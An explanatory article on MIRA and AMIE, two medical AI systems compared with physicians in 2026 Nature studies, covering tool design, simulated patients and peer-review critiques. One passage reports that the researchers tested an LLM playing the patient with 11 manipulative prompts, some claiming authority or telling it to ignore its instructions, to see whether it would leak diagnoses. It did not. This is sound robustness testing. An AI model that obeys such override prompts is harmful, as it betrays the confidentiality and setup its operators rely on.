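# MIRA and AMIE, the medical AI systems compared with doctors in Nature in June 2026

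## What the two papers tested

On 17 June 2026 *Nature* published two studies of artificial intelligence systems that do much of a doctor's work with a patient, from asking questions and ordering tests to suggesting a diagnosis and writing a treatment plan. MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) comes from a German academic team, and AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) comes from Google. The publisher announced the studies together in a press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and said that both systems performed "at least as well as physicians".

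Each system is built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to read and write language. MIRA uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, and AMIE uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer models had overtaken both LLMs by the time the papers came out, according to The Decoder's news report *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

MIRA is an agent, an LLM that takes a series of actions with software tools and chooses each one based on earlier results. Its tools belong to an electronic health record (EHR), the software that hospital staff use to read patient data and place orders. A team led by the oncologist Jakob Kather at TU Dresden ran it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of such software where orders reach no real patients. There it worked through a simulated emergency department with more than 500 cases from real hospital records, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical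 workflows in electronic health records* (2026). *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) reported that MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for four specialists who saw the same cases. The researchers also judged its treatment decisions to be in line with clinical guidelines, and wrote that studies in real hospitals still have to establish its safety.

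The Google study deals with outpatients and a longer stretch of care. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians (PCPs), the doctors patients see first and who treat them over time. Actors played the patients in 100 scripted scenarios, each with several visits. Specialist reviewers rated AMIE's management as no worse than the PCPs', and rated it higher for the precision of its tests and treatments and for following guidelines.

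### Diagnosis and management

Deciding on tests, treatment and follow-up, which researchers call management reasoning, is a different skill from naming a disease. One of the AMIE study's cases shows the difference. Google's team published it at length in *Detailed view of two sample scenarios* (2026).

The patient is a fictional 53-year-old accountant in Nottingham. She has had pain in her fingers and feet for four months, worst in the mornings, with some swelling and stiffness. Her mother had arthritis, but she doesn't know what kind. From this, both AMIE and the human PCP ranked rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints, as the most likely cause. By the second visit, the diagnosis is almost certain because her X-rays show eroded joints and an antibody typical of the disease is at six times the upper limit of normal.

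The two plans differed on what to do next. AMIE prescribed methotrexate, a drug that slows the disease, at 7.5 mg once a week, with folic acid to limit side effects and steps for raising the dose. Its plan also included physiotherapy, a return visit in four weeks, and blood and liver tests at the start and after four weeks. The PCP told the patient she would start on a drug of the same class and named four candidates without choosing one. The PCP also wanted hepatitis and tuberculosis tests before the first dose and an in-person physical examination, none of which were in AMIE's plan for that visit.

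Although AMIE and the PCP agreed on the disease in this visit, the specialists judged that neither had recommended the appropriate treatment. They rated AMIE's treatment as precise enough, but not the PCP's.

Management is therefore also harder to mark than diagnosis. According to the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), early research on the subject dealt with decisions that had clear right answers, such as which antibiotic to use against a microbe already identified in the laboratory. A plan for a chronic illness has no such clear answer, so Google's team borrowed the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which clinicians see actors playing scripted patients and examiners score the clinicians on set criteria. Medical licensing bodies in many countries use the format. Examiners usually combine a checklist for the case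 with broader judgements of how the clinician did, because there is more than one way to conduct a good consultation.

### How the studies keep score

Both papers lean on a few measures that are easy to misread.

One task in the MIRA study was to write down the medicines each patient took at home. The four specialists had low recall, the share of the correct items that someone chose, but high precision, the share of the chosen items that were correct. According to the supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Kather, 2026), the reference records listed 1,376 medicines for the patients in the comparison. The specialists' entries covered 172 of them, a recall of 12.5%, even with full credit for a general instruction to continue home medications. They entered 174 in all, so their precision was 98.9%. Kather does not read the omissions as poor medicine, because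 emergency doctors often put off the full medication list, or leave it to a colleague, while they deal with the acute problem.

In a paired comparison, MIRA and the specialists diagnosed the same 311 cases, so neither side had easier patients. MIRA alone was right in 48 cases and the specialists alone in 18. The overall percentages imply that both were right in about 225 and both wrong in about 20. Only the 66 cases where one side was right and the other wrong help show which is better. If the two sides were equally good, those cases should split roughly evenly, and a split as lopsided as 48 to 18 would come up by chance about three times in 10,000.

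The same counts show that the 78.1% belongs to the four board-certified specialists, not to a panel of six physicians, as Nature Asia reports. A lead of 30 cases in 311 is just under ten percentage points, which is the gap between MIRA and those specialists. A separate group of specialists and residents (doctors still in training) did worse.

Saab and colleagues report a different type of main result for AMIE, that it was "non-inferior" to the PCPs. The term comes from drug trials and means no worse than a comparator by more than a margin, or some other criterion, set for the test. For example, if researchers decide beforehand to tolerate a loss of five points, the new method passes if their data put the true difference between two points worse and six points better. It fails if the range extends to eight points worse, even if the two averages are identical. This is a stricter standard than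 finding no significant difference, since a small study can easily miss a large difference. But it is a weaker claim than superiority, and its value depends on the margin, which Saab and colleagues don't give in their abstract.

### Two earlier studies

Two years before MIRA, LLMs had done badly on very similar material. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested them on the cases of 2,400 patients in MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from one Boston hospital. All had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain and turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The models were Meta's Llama 2 and several others derived from it.

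For 80 of these patients, the researchers gave the models all the information needed for a diagnosis at once and compared them with four hospital doctors. The models scored 16 to 25 percentage points lower on average, matching the doctors only on appendicitis, the easiest of the four conditions. The researchers then made three of the models request examinations, laboratory tests and scans themselves, as a doctor on duty must. Accuracy across the whole set of patients fell by another 11 to 13 points, and Llama 2 Chat diagnosed 45.5% of them correctly.

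Some of the failures were basic. Given a lab value and its normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognised a low result as low only 26.5% of the time. The models tried to use a nonexistent tool once every two to five patients. They often diagnosed better from a single type of test than from the full set, and changing the order of the information could shift accuracy on one disease by up to 18 points. Their treatment advice was worst for the sickest patients, for whom they tended to miss the need for major interventions. Hager and colleagues concluded that LLMs of that time were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own, and these results support that conclusion.

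It is less clear how far the result applies to other models. The rules on MIMIC data at the time barred researchers from sending records to outside companies' servers, so Hager and colleagues could not test GPT-4 or Google's medical models. They also supplied each patient's history as written text, so no model had to question anyone. The doctors did only the version that provided all the information, which left no human benchmark for the harder task of deciding what to ask for. The MIRA study addresses these last two limitations by having its agent interview the patient and its doctors work under the same constraints.

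In the first AMIE study, AMIE and the PCPs each had only one conversation with a patient. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, drew up 159 scenarios with clinical providers in Canada, the United Kingdom and India. Actors played each patient over text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 PCPs, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialists then rated the transcripts, diagnoses and proposed plans. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses was more accurate than the PCPs', whether the specialists counted only the first entry or the first ten. AMIE was also rated higher on 30 of the specialists' 32 scales and on 25 of the actors' 26, several of which concerned empathy.

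In a follow-up analysis, the researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the PCPs' conversations instead of its own. Its diagnoses were about as good as before, and better than the PCPs'. So AMIE's questions had drawn out roughly the same information as the PCPs' questions, and its diagnostic advantage came from how it used that information.

The empathy scores should be read with more caution. AMIE wrote much longer replies than the doctors, which may have looked like greater care. The doctors were also unused to consulting by live text chat and had only two pilot sessions to practise. Tu and colleagues acknowledge both points, and also note that most of their scenarios assumed a disease, while much of primary care involves ruling disease out. Only ten of the 159 scenarios were designed around patients with no new worrying diagnosis.

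The specialists in that study rated AMIE's management plans higher, but each scenario ended with the conversation. No patient came back with a test result, a side effect or a drug that hadn't worked. Saab and colleagues set out to fill this gap in the 2026 paper. They list disease progression, response to treatment and safe prescribing as the parts of the job that earlier research had neglected.

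### Simulated encounters, real and invented cases

Neither 2026 study involved a live patient. They simulated their patients in quite different ways, however, and only MIRA's cases came from real records.

Google's team designed AMIE's fictional scenarios to reflect the recommendations of two British sources, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and *BMJ Best Practice*, and the specialists scored agreement with guidelines, among other things. That suits a system with access to those guidelines, though the PCPs could consult them too. The visits were about two days apart, according to the cardiologist Eric Topol in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, so the weeks that a drug like methotrexate needs to work were only simulated.

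The script also determined how the patient fared, whoever treated her. In the arthritis case, she arrives at her third visit somewhat better and taking methotrexate, ibuprofen and a low dose of the steroid prednisone. Neither AMIE nor the PCP had included prednisone in the plan for the second visit, and AMIE's plan was for her to stop the ibuprofen. The ratings therefore reflect how each plan looked to a specialist, but the patient's improvement is not evidence that either plan worked.

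MIRA's 574 cases came from MIMIC-IV, the database that Hager and colleagues had used, and covered eight diagnoses, including pneumonia, pancreatic cancer and blood clots in the lung. A second LLM played the patient and answered from the recorded history, while the laboratory values and scan reports came from the actual patient. The cases therefore had some of the untidiness of hospital data, and the right answer depended on what the hospital's own doctors had concluded. Kather explains that when MIRA ordered a test that the Boston doctors had not, the sandbox could only return a message that no result was available. The problem is worse for treatment, because the record shows only what happened after the care the patient received, so there is no outcome to check when MIRA chose a different treatment.

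## How MIRA works inside a simulated hospital record

MIRA is GPT-4o with written instructions, a set of tools and a link to a server that holds patient records. GPT-4o works here only with text, so it uses a tool by writing the tool's name and the details the tool needs. Ordinary software then carries out the request and sends back the result as text. MIRA repeats this exchange until the case is finished, and chats with the simulated patient in between.

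The supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* includes MIRA's full instructions, which begin "You are a medical superintelligence" and set out four stages: take a history, order tests, decide on treatment and close the case. MIRA may ask at most two questions at a time and must explain each step to the patient.

### Tools and codes

According to TU Dresden, MIRA has eleven tools and more than 85,000 possible actions. Nearly all of those actions are operations and other procedures, which have 85,257 entries in the catalogue. The menus for blood, urine and microbiology list a total of 450 tests.

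| Tool | What MIRA enters | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Patient History | Nothing | Earlier documents, for pancreatic cancer cases |
| Physical Examination | Nothing | None |
| Blood | A list of values to measure | 246 |
| Urine | A list of values to measure | 28 |
| Microbiology | A list of tests | 176 |
| Imaging | Type of scan, body region, note to the radiologist | 16 types, 19 regions |
| Procedure Search | A search term | Up to 10 matches from 85,257 |
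| Procedure | The exact name of one match | The matches found |
| Medication | Drug, dose, timing and route | 33 routes, such as oral or intravenous |
| Plan | Nothing | None |
| Admission | A short diagnosis | Free text |

The supplement also describes a twelfth tool, CloseCase, which can discharge a patient as well as admit them. It is probably for a separate test of whether MIRA chooses correctly between the two, because all 574 patients in the main study had been admitted to hospital.

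Hospital software usually lets a doctor order a standard panel of blood tests with one click. The simulated record's menu has no panels, so MIRA has to request each value by name, and the doctors in the study had to tick them one by one.

Behind the menus are standard codes, which hospitals need because different laboratories and software makers use different names for the same thing. Topol lists five coding systems in MIRA's setup:

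- ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, codes diagnoses. Acute appendicitis is K35. American hospitals use a companion list for procedures.
- LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes) covers laboratory tests and other measurements, such as a white blood cell count.
- RxNorm, an American system, identifies drugs by ingredient, strength and form, and links brand names to generic ones.
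- ATC (Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical) sorts drugs into classes by the part of the body they act on and what they do there. The antibiotic ceftriaxone is J01DD04, where J stands for drugs against infection.
- SNOMED CT is a much broader dictionary of clinical terms, with codes for symptoms, findings, body sites and procedures.

A diagram in the supplement also includes NDC, a US code for drugs as they are packaged and sold, and OMOP, a common format and vocabulary for research databases.

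MIRA passes orders containing these codes from one computer system to another using Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard format for exchanging health data. FHIR divides a record into small linked documents called "resources". There is one for the patient, one for each order and one for each result. The code inside an order or result shows which test or drug it concerns.

*MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo on FHIR* explains that the FHIR standard is meant to let software from different vendors share data. Most FHIR datasets available when that project began were synthetic, so its team converted a demonstration version of the Boston database to FHIR. MIRA's code also includes scripts that prepare the Boston data and match it to standard codes. One of *Nature*'s referees considered the use of FHIR a major strength of the study because it offers a practical way to connect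 an agent to real hospital systems.

### One order from request to result

The supplement illustrates an order with a simplified case of pneumonia, in which MIRA requests a chest scan for a patient with a cough and a fever.

1. MIRA calls the imaging tool and fills in three fields. The type of scan is CT and the region is the chest. A note gives the radiologist the symptoms, mentions weak breath sounds on both sides, and asks whether pneumonia could be ruled out.
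2. The tool sends these choices to the server as a FHIR request, which creates a new order in the patient's record.
3. The software looks for a matching scan in the data from the patient's real hospital stay. If it finds one, it posts the radiologist's report as an Observation, the FHIR resource for results.
4. MIRA receives the report as text. In this case the report describes dense consolidation, meaning lung tissue filled with fluid or pus instead of air, in the upper part of the left lung.
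5. The report joins the conversation so far, and MIRA chooses its next action with all of it in view. Here it diagnoses pneumonia, admits the patient, and prescribes two antibiotics along with the patient's usual medicines.

Blood tests work the same way, except that one request can cover dozens of values. Each result comes back with its normal range. The pneumonia patient's white cell count is 13.6, above the normal range of 4.0 to 10.0, which fits an infection. Creatinine is slightly high, a possible sign of poor kidney function, which can affect drug doses. Three of the values MIRA requested come back as "N/A" because the Boston hospital had no result for them.

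For each test, the server releases only the earliest result from the hospital stay. Later results would show the effects of treatment, and the simulation is supposed to start with an untreated patient.

### Planning and the limit on turns

Once MIRA has the patient's history, it must call the Plan tool, which gives the LLM the conversation and any results, with a separate set of instructions. The LLM returns a list of next actions with if-else branches, such as ordering a CT scan if no ultrasound is available. MIRA must follow this plan strictly, then call the tool again when the test results are back and once more before closing the case.

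The planning instructions strongly favour thoroughness. They ask for a comprehensive list of blood tests and the most accurate scan, such as a chest CT rather than an X-ray. They also require MIRA to write out every medicine the patient takes and forbid shorthand such as "Request all pre-existing medication". Some of MIRA's habits therefore reflect its instructions as much as clinical judgement. A referee objected that the first version of the medication comparison measured compliance with a prompt.

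MIRA's instructions require it to take a history before ordering tests and to order tests before starting treatment. The supplement describes its typical course for a urinary tract infection as history, plan, examination findings, revised plan, blood and urine tests, cultures, imaging if necessary, drugs, a last look at the plan, and admission. Kather's team presents this as evidence that MIRA reproduces the routine of a hospital, but the same caution applies here because the instructions dictate the broad order. MIRA chooses what to ask and order within each stage.

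MIRA chose its own next step but could take no more than 20 conversational turns per case, while the doctors had no limit. Kather told the referees that this made the test stricter for MIRA than for the doctors. Topol lists the cap among the ways the study falls short of real medicine.

The cap probably made little difference in most cases. If a turn is one message and one reply, 20 turns allow up to 40 questions. For a different purpose, the researchers split the patient's side of 80 conversations into single statements and counted 1,344, or about 17 per conversation. A single reply could contain several statements, so the average patient spoke fewer than 20 times.

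### An illustrative appendicitis case

Appendicitis was the most common diagnosis in the study, with 148 of the 574 cases. The example below follows MIRA's published instructions and menus, but the patient and his results are fictional.

A 24-year-old man comes to the emergency department with abdominal pain. MIRA starts with only that complaint, so it asks him to describe what happened. He says the pain began around his navel yesterday and has moved to the lower right. The LLM playing him is limited to one to three sentences when answering an open question, so MIRA has to ask separately about fever, vomiting, allergies, earlier operations and medicines. It learns that he feels sick and uses an inhaler for asthma.

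MIRA calls the Plan tool. The plan is to get the examination findings, then blood and urine tests, then an abdominal ultrasound, with CT as the fallback.

The examination tool returns a short text describing tenderness in the lower right abdomen and muscles that tense when a doctor presses there. MIRA then requests about twenty blood values by name. The white cell count is high at 14.8, which supports appendicitis but also fits many other infections. Creatinine is normal. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, comes back as "N/A".

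The ultrasound request also returns no result, because this patient never had an ultrasound. The plan allows for this, so MIRA requests an abdominal CT and asks about appendicitis in a note. The radiologist's report describes a swollen appendix with inflamed fat around it and no abscess.

With the diagnosis fairly clear, MIRA goes back to the Plan tool to plan treatment. The tool's instructions happen to include an example order that suits this patient: 1 g of ceftriaxone every 24 hours and 500 mg of metronidazole every 8 hours, both given into a vein. MIRA enters each antibiotic in a form with separate fields for the name, dose, unit, timing and route. It also adds a painkiller and the patient's own inhaler.

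MIRA requests surgery in two steps. It first searches the catalogue for a term such as "laparoscopic appendectomy", the keyhole operation to remove the appendix, and gets up to ten official names back. It then copies one of them exactly into a procedure request. If none fits, it can search again or leave the procedure out.

Finally, MIRA rechecks the plan, explains the diagnosis and the operation to the patient, and closes the case by calling the Admission tool with the diagnosis "acute appendicitis".

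In a hospital, the surgery request would only start a discussion. The sandbox has no surgeon to accept or refuse it, and no operation follows. One referee, a surgeon, found this part of MIRA the most questionable, because surgeons need to be convinced themselves before they operate. Kather replied that a version for real use could alert the on-call surgical team to a possible emergency and leave the choice of procedure to them.

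### Recorded findings and missing results

When MIRA calls the examination tool, it gets the findings that a doctor in Boston wrote down after examining the real patient. The tool has no settings, so MIRA decides only whether to use it. The doctor decided where to press, noticed if the patient winced and judged whether it mattered. The first manuscript described MIRA as "performing a physical examination", and the team changed the wording after a referee complained.

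For scans, MIRA similarly reads a report in which a radiologist has already identified the abnormal finding and often named the likely cause. Emergency doctors rely on such reports too, though many also look at the images.

The rule that MIRA gets "N/A" for any test the patient never had in Boston drew a sharper objection. According to Kather, the records contain around 36 different blood values per case from the first 24 hours, compared with 246 on the menu. So in a typical case, about six in seven of the blood tests MIRA could order have no result.

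A referee argued that this made the simulation unrealistic, since a doctor who orders an available test normally gets a result. The referee proposed a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a clinician would secretly play the record system. The clinician could supply results for tests that the real patient never had, and add delays and shortages.

Kather's team defended the rule as a safeguard. The main alternative is to have an LLM make up a plausible result, as Microsoft does in MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses published cases by ordering tests step by step. For the patients in this study, one of whom was taking 26 medicines, the made-up values would have to be consistent with every other illness and drug in the record. A small error in an invented value could mislead MIRA, and the researchers would have no real value to check it against. The team also compared "N/A" to ordinary hospital problems,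 such as a broken laboratory machine or a spoiled blood sample, where a doctor has to manage without the result or find another way. The team left the Wizard of Oz experiment for a future study.

The argument against invented results is convincing, because if a simulation makes up laboratory values, a wrong diagnosis could come from either the agent or the simulation. But the comparison with a broken machine is weaker. Machines break down more or less at random, whereas "N/A" appears where the Boston doctors chose not to order a test. An unusual test that would have settled the diagnosis returns nothing if they didn't order it, while an available scan report shows that the patient's own doctor thought the scan worthwhile. The simulation therefore favours anyone who investigates a case as the original doctors did. The doctors in the study worked under the same rule, so this doesn't obviously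 tilt the comparison towards MIRA, but it makes the accuracy figures harder to apply to a real department.

The referee also called the environment static. Kather's team answered that results arrive only after MIRA orders them, which preserves the sequence of a real visit. That is true, but the patient's condition never changes. Because the server returns only the first result of each test, MIRA can't repeat a blood test to see whether the patient is getting worse. Doctors often do this when they suspect early appendicitis but aren't sure.

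### The history tool for pancreatic cancer

In the 23 pancreatic cancer cases, MIRA also had information from other hospitals. Many of these patients had arrived with papers from elsewhere, such as a CT report describing a mass in the pancreas or a biopsy result. The Boston hospital's structured data did not include these papers, but its doctors summarised them in the free text of their discharge letters. Patients could not always have supplied this information themselves, because hospitals sometimes sent each other results that the patients did not know.

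Kather's team therefore extracted the earlier findings from the letters and made them available through the Patient History tool. The extraction instructions cover scans and biopsies from before the admission and exclude anything the Boston doctors learned during it. The team also added one line to MIRA's instructions for these cases so that it would check for information from previous visits or outside sources after questioning the patient.

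The tool makes these cases fairer, but it also makes some of them easier. The extraction form has a field for whether the patient already had a confirmed diagnosis of pancreatic cancer on arrival. When a patient did, a doctor or agent who opens the file can read the diagnosis there. The study's results for pancreatic cancer therefore reflect some mixture of diagnosing patients and looking up existing diagnoses.

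### Why the lists are closed

An LLM with no limits on what it can request may request things that don't exist, as Hager and colleagues found when their models called made-up tools. MIRA's menus guard against this. A blood test must be one of the 246 on the list, and a procedure request must match a catalogue entry word for word, so MIRA searches the catalogue first. One referee thought this was among the most useful ideas in the paper and likely to make an LLM safer in clinical use.

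A closed list can stop MIRA from placing orders that don't exist, but MIRA can still choose a bad one. For example, nothing in the published lists prevents it from ordering a mammogram of a knee. Drug orders are less protected. The tool description has fixed lists for the route and the unit of time, but not for the drug's name or the size of the dose, where a mistake could do the most harm.

Kather agreed with the referee and suggested further checks for later versions, which a fixed format would make possible. A doctor could approve or edit each order with a click before it takes effect. A second agent could look up a patient's kidney function before accepting a drug that can damage the kidneys, and a timer could block the same prescription from going through twice. MIRA ran without these checks in the study.

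### The code and the change of name

In the first round of review, two referees reported that they had received no code, and a third had only the prompts. Kather's team answered that it had submitted everything with the manuscript, but the files had not reached the referees. The team had not made the code public because the documentation names the eight diagnoses, and it was about to recruit more doctors who were not supposed to know them. One referee later went through the code and found "no obvious mistake".

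The team promised the referees that it would release the code on GitHub under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it. The package includes the FHIR environment, MIRA, the LLM that plays the patient, the evaluation scripts, and an example patient with a blood clot in the lung. The final letter to the editors also refers to files that list the exact software versions. Anyone who wants to repeat the whole study will still need access to MIMIC-IV, which requires training and a signed data use agreement.

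MIRA was called AIDOC until the second round of peer review. A referee pointed out that Aidoc is already the name of a company that sells radiology AI, including products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, and asked for a new name. The early referee reports and replies therefore refer to MIRA as AIDOC.

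## The simulated patients MIRA questioned

MIRA and the doctors in the study took each history by typing questions to the patient agent, an LLM that played the patient. Its answers were their main source of information about how the illness began and which medicines the patient took at home.

This gives the patient agent a lot of influence over the results. If it revealed the diagnosis, the study would mostly measure MIRA's reading comprehension. If its answers changed with the wording of a question, some of the results would be due to chance. And if it described its illness more clearly than sick people do, MIRA's measured accuracy would be higher than its accuracy in a real hospital, even if the rest of the study was sound.

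### What the patient agent knew

For each case, Kather's team gave the LLM the main symptom, the list of home medicines and the history of present illness, all taken from the Boston records. The history of present illness is the doctor's notes on how the problem started and developed. In the peer-review file of *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Kather says the LLM did not get the full discharge letter or the account of the hospital stay.

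This separation wasn't perfect. In the instructions in the supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, the LLM is told that the history may include events from later in the hospital stay, such as procedures in the emergency department, and that it must ignore these and never reveal them. So in some cases the LLM may have had later information, with only an instruction to stop it from revealing any.

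The other instructions tell the LLM to speak like a layperson, answer closed questions without adding anything, and stick to the notes. The patient doesn't know any detail that the notes lack, such as the dose of a drug, and doesn't have any symptom that the notes don't mention.

The rule about symptoms stops the LLM from making things up, but it also makes the simulated patient deny any symptom the notes don't mention. If the Boston doctor never asked about night sweats, or asked and didn't write down the answer, the simulated patient will say no even if the real patient would have said yes. A missing test result comes back as "N/A", but MIRA gets the same answer for an unrecorded symptom as for one the patient didn't have.

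### Consistency and faithfulness

In the second round of peer review, a referee accepted the case for an LLM patient but asked for proof that it was reliable. Kather's team responded with several new checks.

To test whether the simulated patients answered consistently, the team sampled 622 questions from the study's conversations: 300 from MIRA, 107 from the four board-certified specialists and 215 from the separate group of six residents and specialists. An LLM reworded each question without changing its meaning. The researchers then put the new version to a fresh copy of the patient agent, given the same conversation up to that point. A physician compared the two answers and found them consistent in 618 of the 622 pairs, or 99.4%. An LLM judge rated 98.9% of the pairs consistent.

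The LLM judge was instructed to count two answers as consistent if one real patient could have given both, so a short answer and a detailed one pass if they don't conflict. For example, the patient agent could mention vomiting in one answer and leave it out of the other. The check therefore shows that the agent rarely contradicts itself, but a doctor's choice of words could still affect how much it reveals.

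The physician also checked whether the same answers matched the recorded history. Excluding replies with no medical content, such as "Thank you", the physician judged that 99.3% of the original answers and 99.1% of the answers to reworded questions matched. This supports Nature Asia's statement that the patient agent's responses match the clinical notes. But under the judge's instructions, denying an unrecorded symptom counts as a match, so the check can't detect the false denials described above. The check also relies on a doctor's notes, which may differ from what the patient felt.

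### Did the patient give away the diagnosis?

The team also audited all 933 conversations from the main comparison, three for each of the 311 patients. The patient agent never revealed the diagnosis prematurely. In 31 conversations (3.3%), it mentioned tests from before the hospital visit, which a real patient might well do. Eight of these were with MIRA, seven with the board-certified specialists and 16 with the other doctors, so MIRA had no obvious advantage.

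The audit found no leaks in 933 conversations, but the patient agent could still leak occasionally. Suppose it gave away the diagnosis in 0.4% of conversations, or one in 250. Each conversation would have a 99.6% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 933 were clean would be 0.996^933, or about 2.4%. The team's 95% confidence interval extends to a leak rate of about 0.4%, where the chance of seeing no leaks falls to 2.5%. If the true rate were one in 1,000, about 39% of audits this size would find no leaks.

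The calculation treats the 933 conversations as independent, although each history was used three times. Counting each patient once gives 0 out of 311 and raises the limit to about 1.2%, or fewer than four patients. MIRA led the board-certified specialists by 30 cases, so leaks of this kind can't explain its lead.

Kather's team then tried to trick the simulated patients into revealing their diagnoses. It wrote 11 manipulative prompts and tried each one on 80 patients, ten for each diagnosis. In some prompts the team claimed authority over the patient agent, in some it told the agent to ignore its instructions, and in others it disguised the request as something harmless. None of the 880 replies revealed the diagnosis, although 119 mentioned earlier tests.

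Of those 119 replies, 97 came from pancreatic cancer cases, and nine of the ten patients with that disease mentioned earlier tests at least once. This is realistic, since other hospitals had often examined these patients first. But it makes a leak hard to distinguish from an ordinary history, because a patient who says that a scan found a mass in the pancreas has revealed most of the diagnosis without naming the disease.

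### Anxious, mistaken and French-speaking patients

A referee asked how MIRA would perform with patients who behaved differently or spoke another language. The team took 80 cases, again ten for each diagnosis, and ran each case six times, each time with a different change to the patient agent's instructions. They compared each of the 480 runs with MIRA's result for the same patient under the usual instructions.

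| Patient's behaviour | MIRA's accuracy | Cases that became wrong | Cases that became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions | 94% | | |
| Very anxious about a fatal diagnosis | 92% | 4 | 3 |
| Speaks only German | 89% | 7 | 3 |
| Speaks only French | 88% | 6 | 1 |
| Keeps mentioning a friend with similar symptoms who had cancer | 88% | 7 | 2 |
| Insists on being healthy | 86% | 8 | 2 |
| Claims to be of a different sex | 84% | 9 | 1 |

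Accuracy fell under all six changes in these experiments, by about six points on average. Across the 480 runs, 41 diagnoses went from right to wrong, while only 12 went from wrong to right. These results don't support Kather's statement to the referees that there was no performance degradation.

None of the six drops was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons, but with 80 patients, a real drop of five or ten points can easily miss that threshold. For the patients who claimed a different sex, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a loss of 17.5. For those who insisted they were healthy, it runs from no loss to a loss of 15 points. Anxiety seems to have made little difference. The other changes probably did some harm, but the experiment was too small to estimate precisely how much.

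The losses also varied by disease. MIRA diagnosed every appendicitis and pancreatic cancer patient correctly under all six changes. In cholecystitis, its accuracy fell from ten out of ten to between six and nine, and was lowest when patients talked about the friend with cancer. Ten patients per disease is too few to say much about any one disease, but misleading remarks from patients do seem to have caused some wrong diagnoses.

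The false claim about sex is harder to interpret. The test results and scan reports presumably still came from a patient of the recorded sex, so MIRA may have faced contradictions that no real patient would produce. The team reports these runs only for MIRA, so it is unclear whether doctors would have lost more or less accuracy with the same patients.

It is also unclear how well an LLM acts a difficult patient. In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024) had one LLM play a doctor and another a patient, and told the LLMs to act out 24 kinds of bias, including distrust of a doctor because of the doctor's background. GPT-4 often acted out these biases only weakly, and in the tests of gender bias it openly refused in 25 of 215 conversations. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 may therefore be a poor model of human bias. Anxiety and denial are less sensitive subjects than prejudice,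 so outright refusals are less likely in Kather's experiment. But the small effect of anxiety could mean either that MIRA handled anxious patients well or that the simulated patients weren't very convincing.

### The "perfect historian" objection

The most persistent criticism of the patient agent came from a referee who thought it described its illness too well. A discharge summary is a coherent account that a doctor writes afterwards. The referee argued that an LLM working from one acts as a "perfect historian" and presents its symptoms more clearly and logically than a real patient would. This might inflate MIRA's performance, because a doctor had already partly made sense of the patient's story.

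Kather replied that the patient agent sees only the history of present illness and reveals it piece by piece in answer to questions. To check this, a physician and an LLM reviewed the patient's statements in 80 conversations and marked those that helped to establish the diagnosis. They marked 22% to 43% of the statements, depending on the disease. In appendicitis, all the useful information came out by the middle of the conversation, while in pancreatitis and diverticulitis it kept coming until the end. So the patients didn't reveal their diagnosis at the start. However, the team had no real conversations to compare these figures with, and Kather says there is no accepted measure of how clear or orderly real patients are.

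He also pointed out that doctors help shape patients' histories through their questions. In one emergency department study he cited, patients spoke for about 12 seconds before someone interrupted them, and only about a fifth finished their opening statement.

This is a good description of emergency medicine, but it strengthens the objection. The Boston doctors had already asked those questions, decided which answers mattered and put them in order. The patient agent takes every sentence from those sorted notes, even if it releases only one at a time and the account of the hospital stay has been left out.

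Kather's best argument is that the doctors questioned the same patient agent under the same conditions, so if the histories were too clear, the doctors had the same advantage. He adds that pneumonia and urinary tract infections remained difficult for both MIRA and the doctors, which would be odd if the histories revealed the diagnoses.

This makes the comparison between MIRA and the doctors much more credible than MIRA's accuracy on its own. The comparison still assumes that clear written histories help both sides equally, which may not be true. An LLM works entirely from text, but a doctor in a hospital also notices when a patient is grey, short of breath or reluctant to answer, and the chat window removed those cues. Rambling or contradictory patients might also trouble MIRA more than an experienced doctor, or less. Unlike real patients, the patient agent almost never contradicted itself,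 which makes the simulation easy to repeat but leaves this question untested.

### Would actors have been better?

The referee had suggested human actors, as in the AMIE studies. Kather agreed that trained actors are the gold standard for testing how well someone takes a history, but said using them would have limited the number of cases. His team had more than three times as many cases as Tu and colleagues.

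He also argued that actors have some of the same faults. They work from prepared scripts, which can include the diagnosis, and the examinations they appear in are designed to reduce variation between patients. Tu and colleagues' actors included medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, who may well describe symptoms more clearly than the public does. Kather cited another study in which medical students found simulated patients less authentic than real ones.

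These warnings about actors are reasonable, but they don't show that an LLM is as good as an actor. An actor can misunderstand a question, forget part of the script or react to a doctor's manner in unplanned ways. Kather's team did not run any of its cases with actors, so it could not measure how much such behaviour would have changed the results.

The choice of LLM playing the patient might matter too. When Schmidgall and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the doctor and varied the patient, the doctor's accuracy was 52% with GPT-4, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral, an open model. They thought this was probably because GPT-4 gave more detailed answers, though the differences are small and chance may account for some of them. Cutting the conversation from 20 exchanges to ten reduced accuracy much more, from 52% to 25%. These are older models, but the results suggest that a diagnostic score depends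 partly on how much the simulated patient says and how many exchanges the doctor gets.

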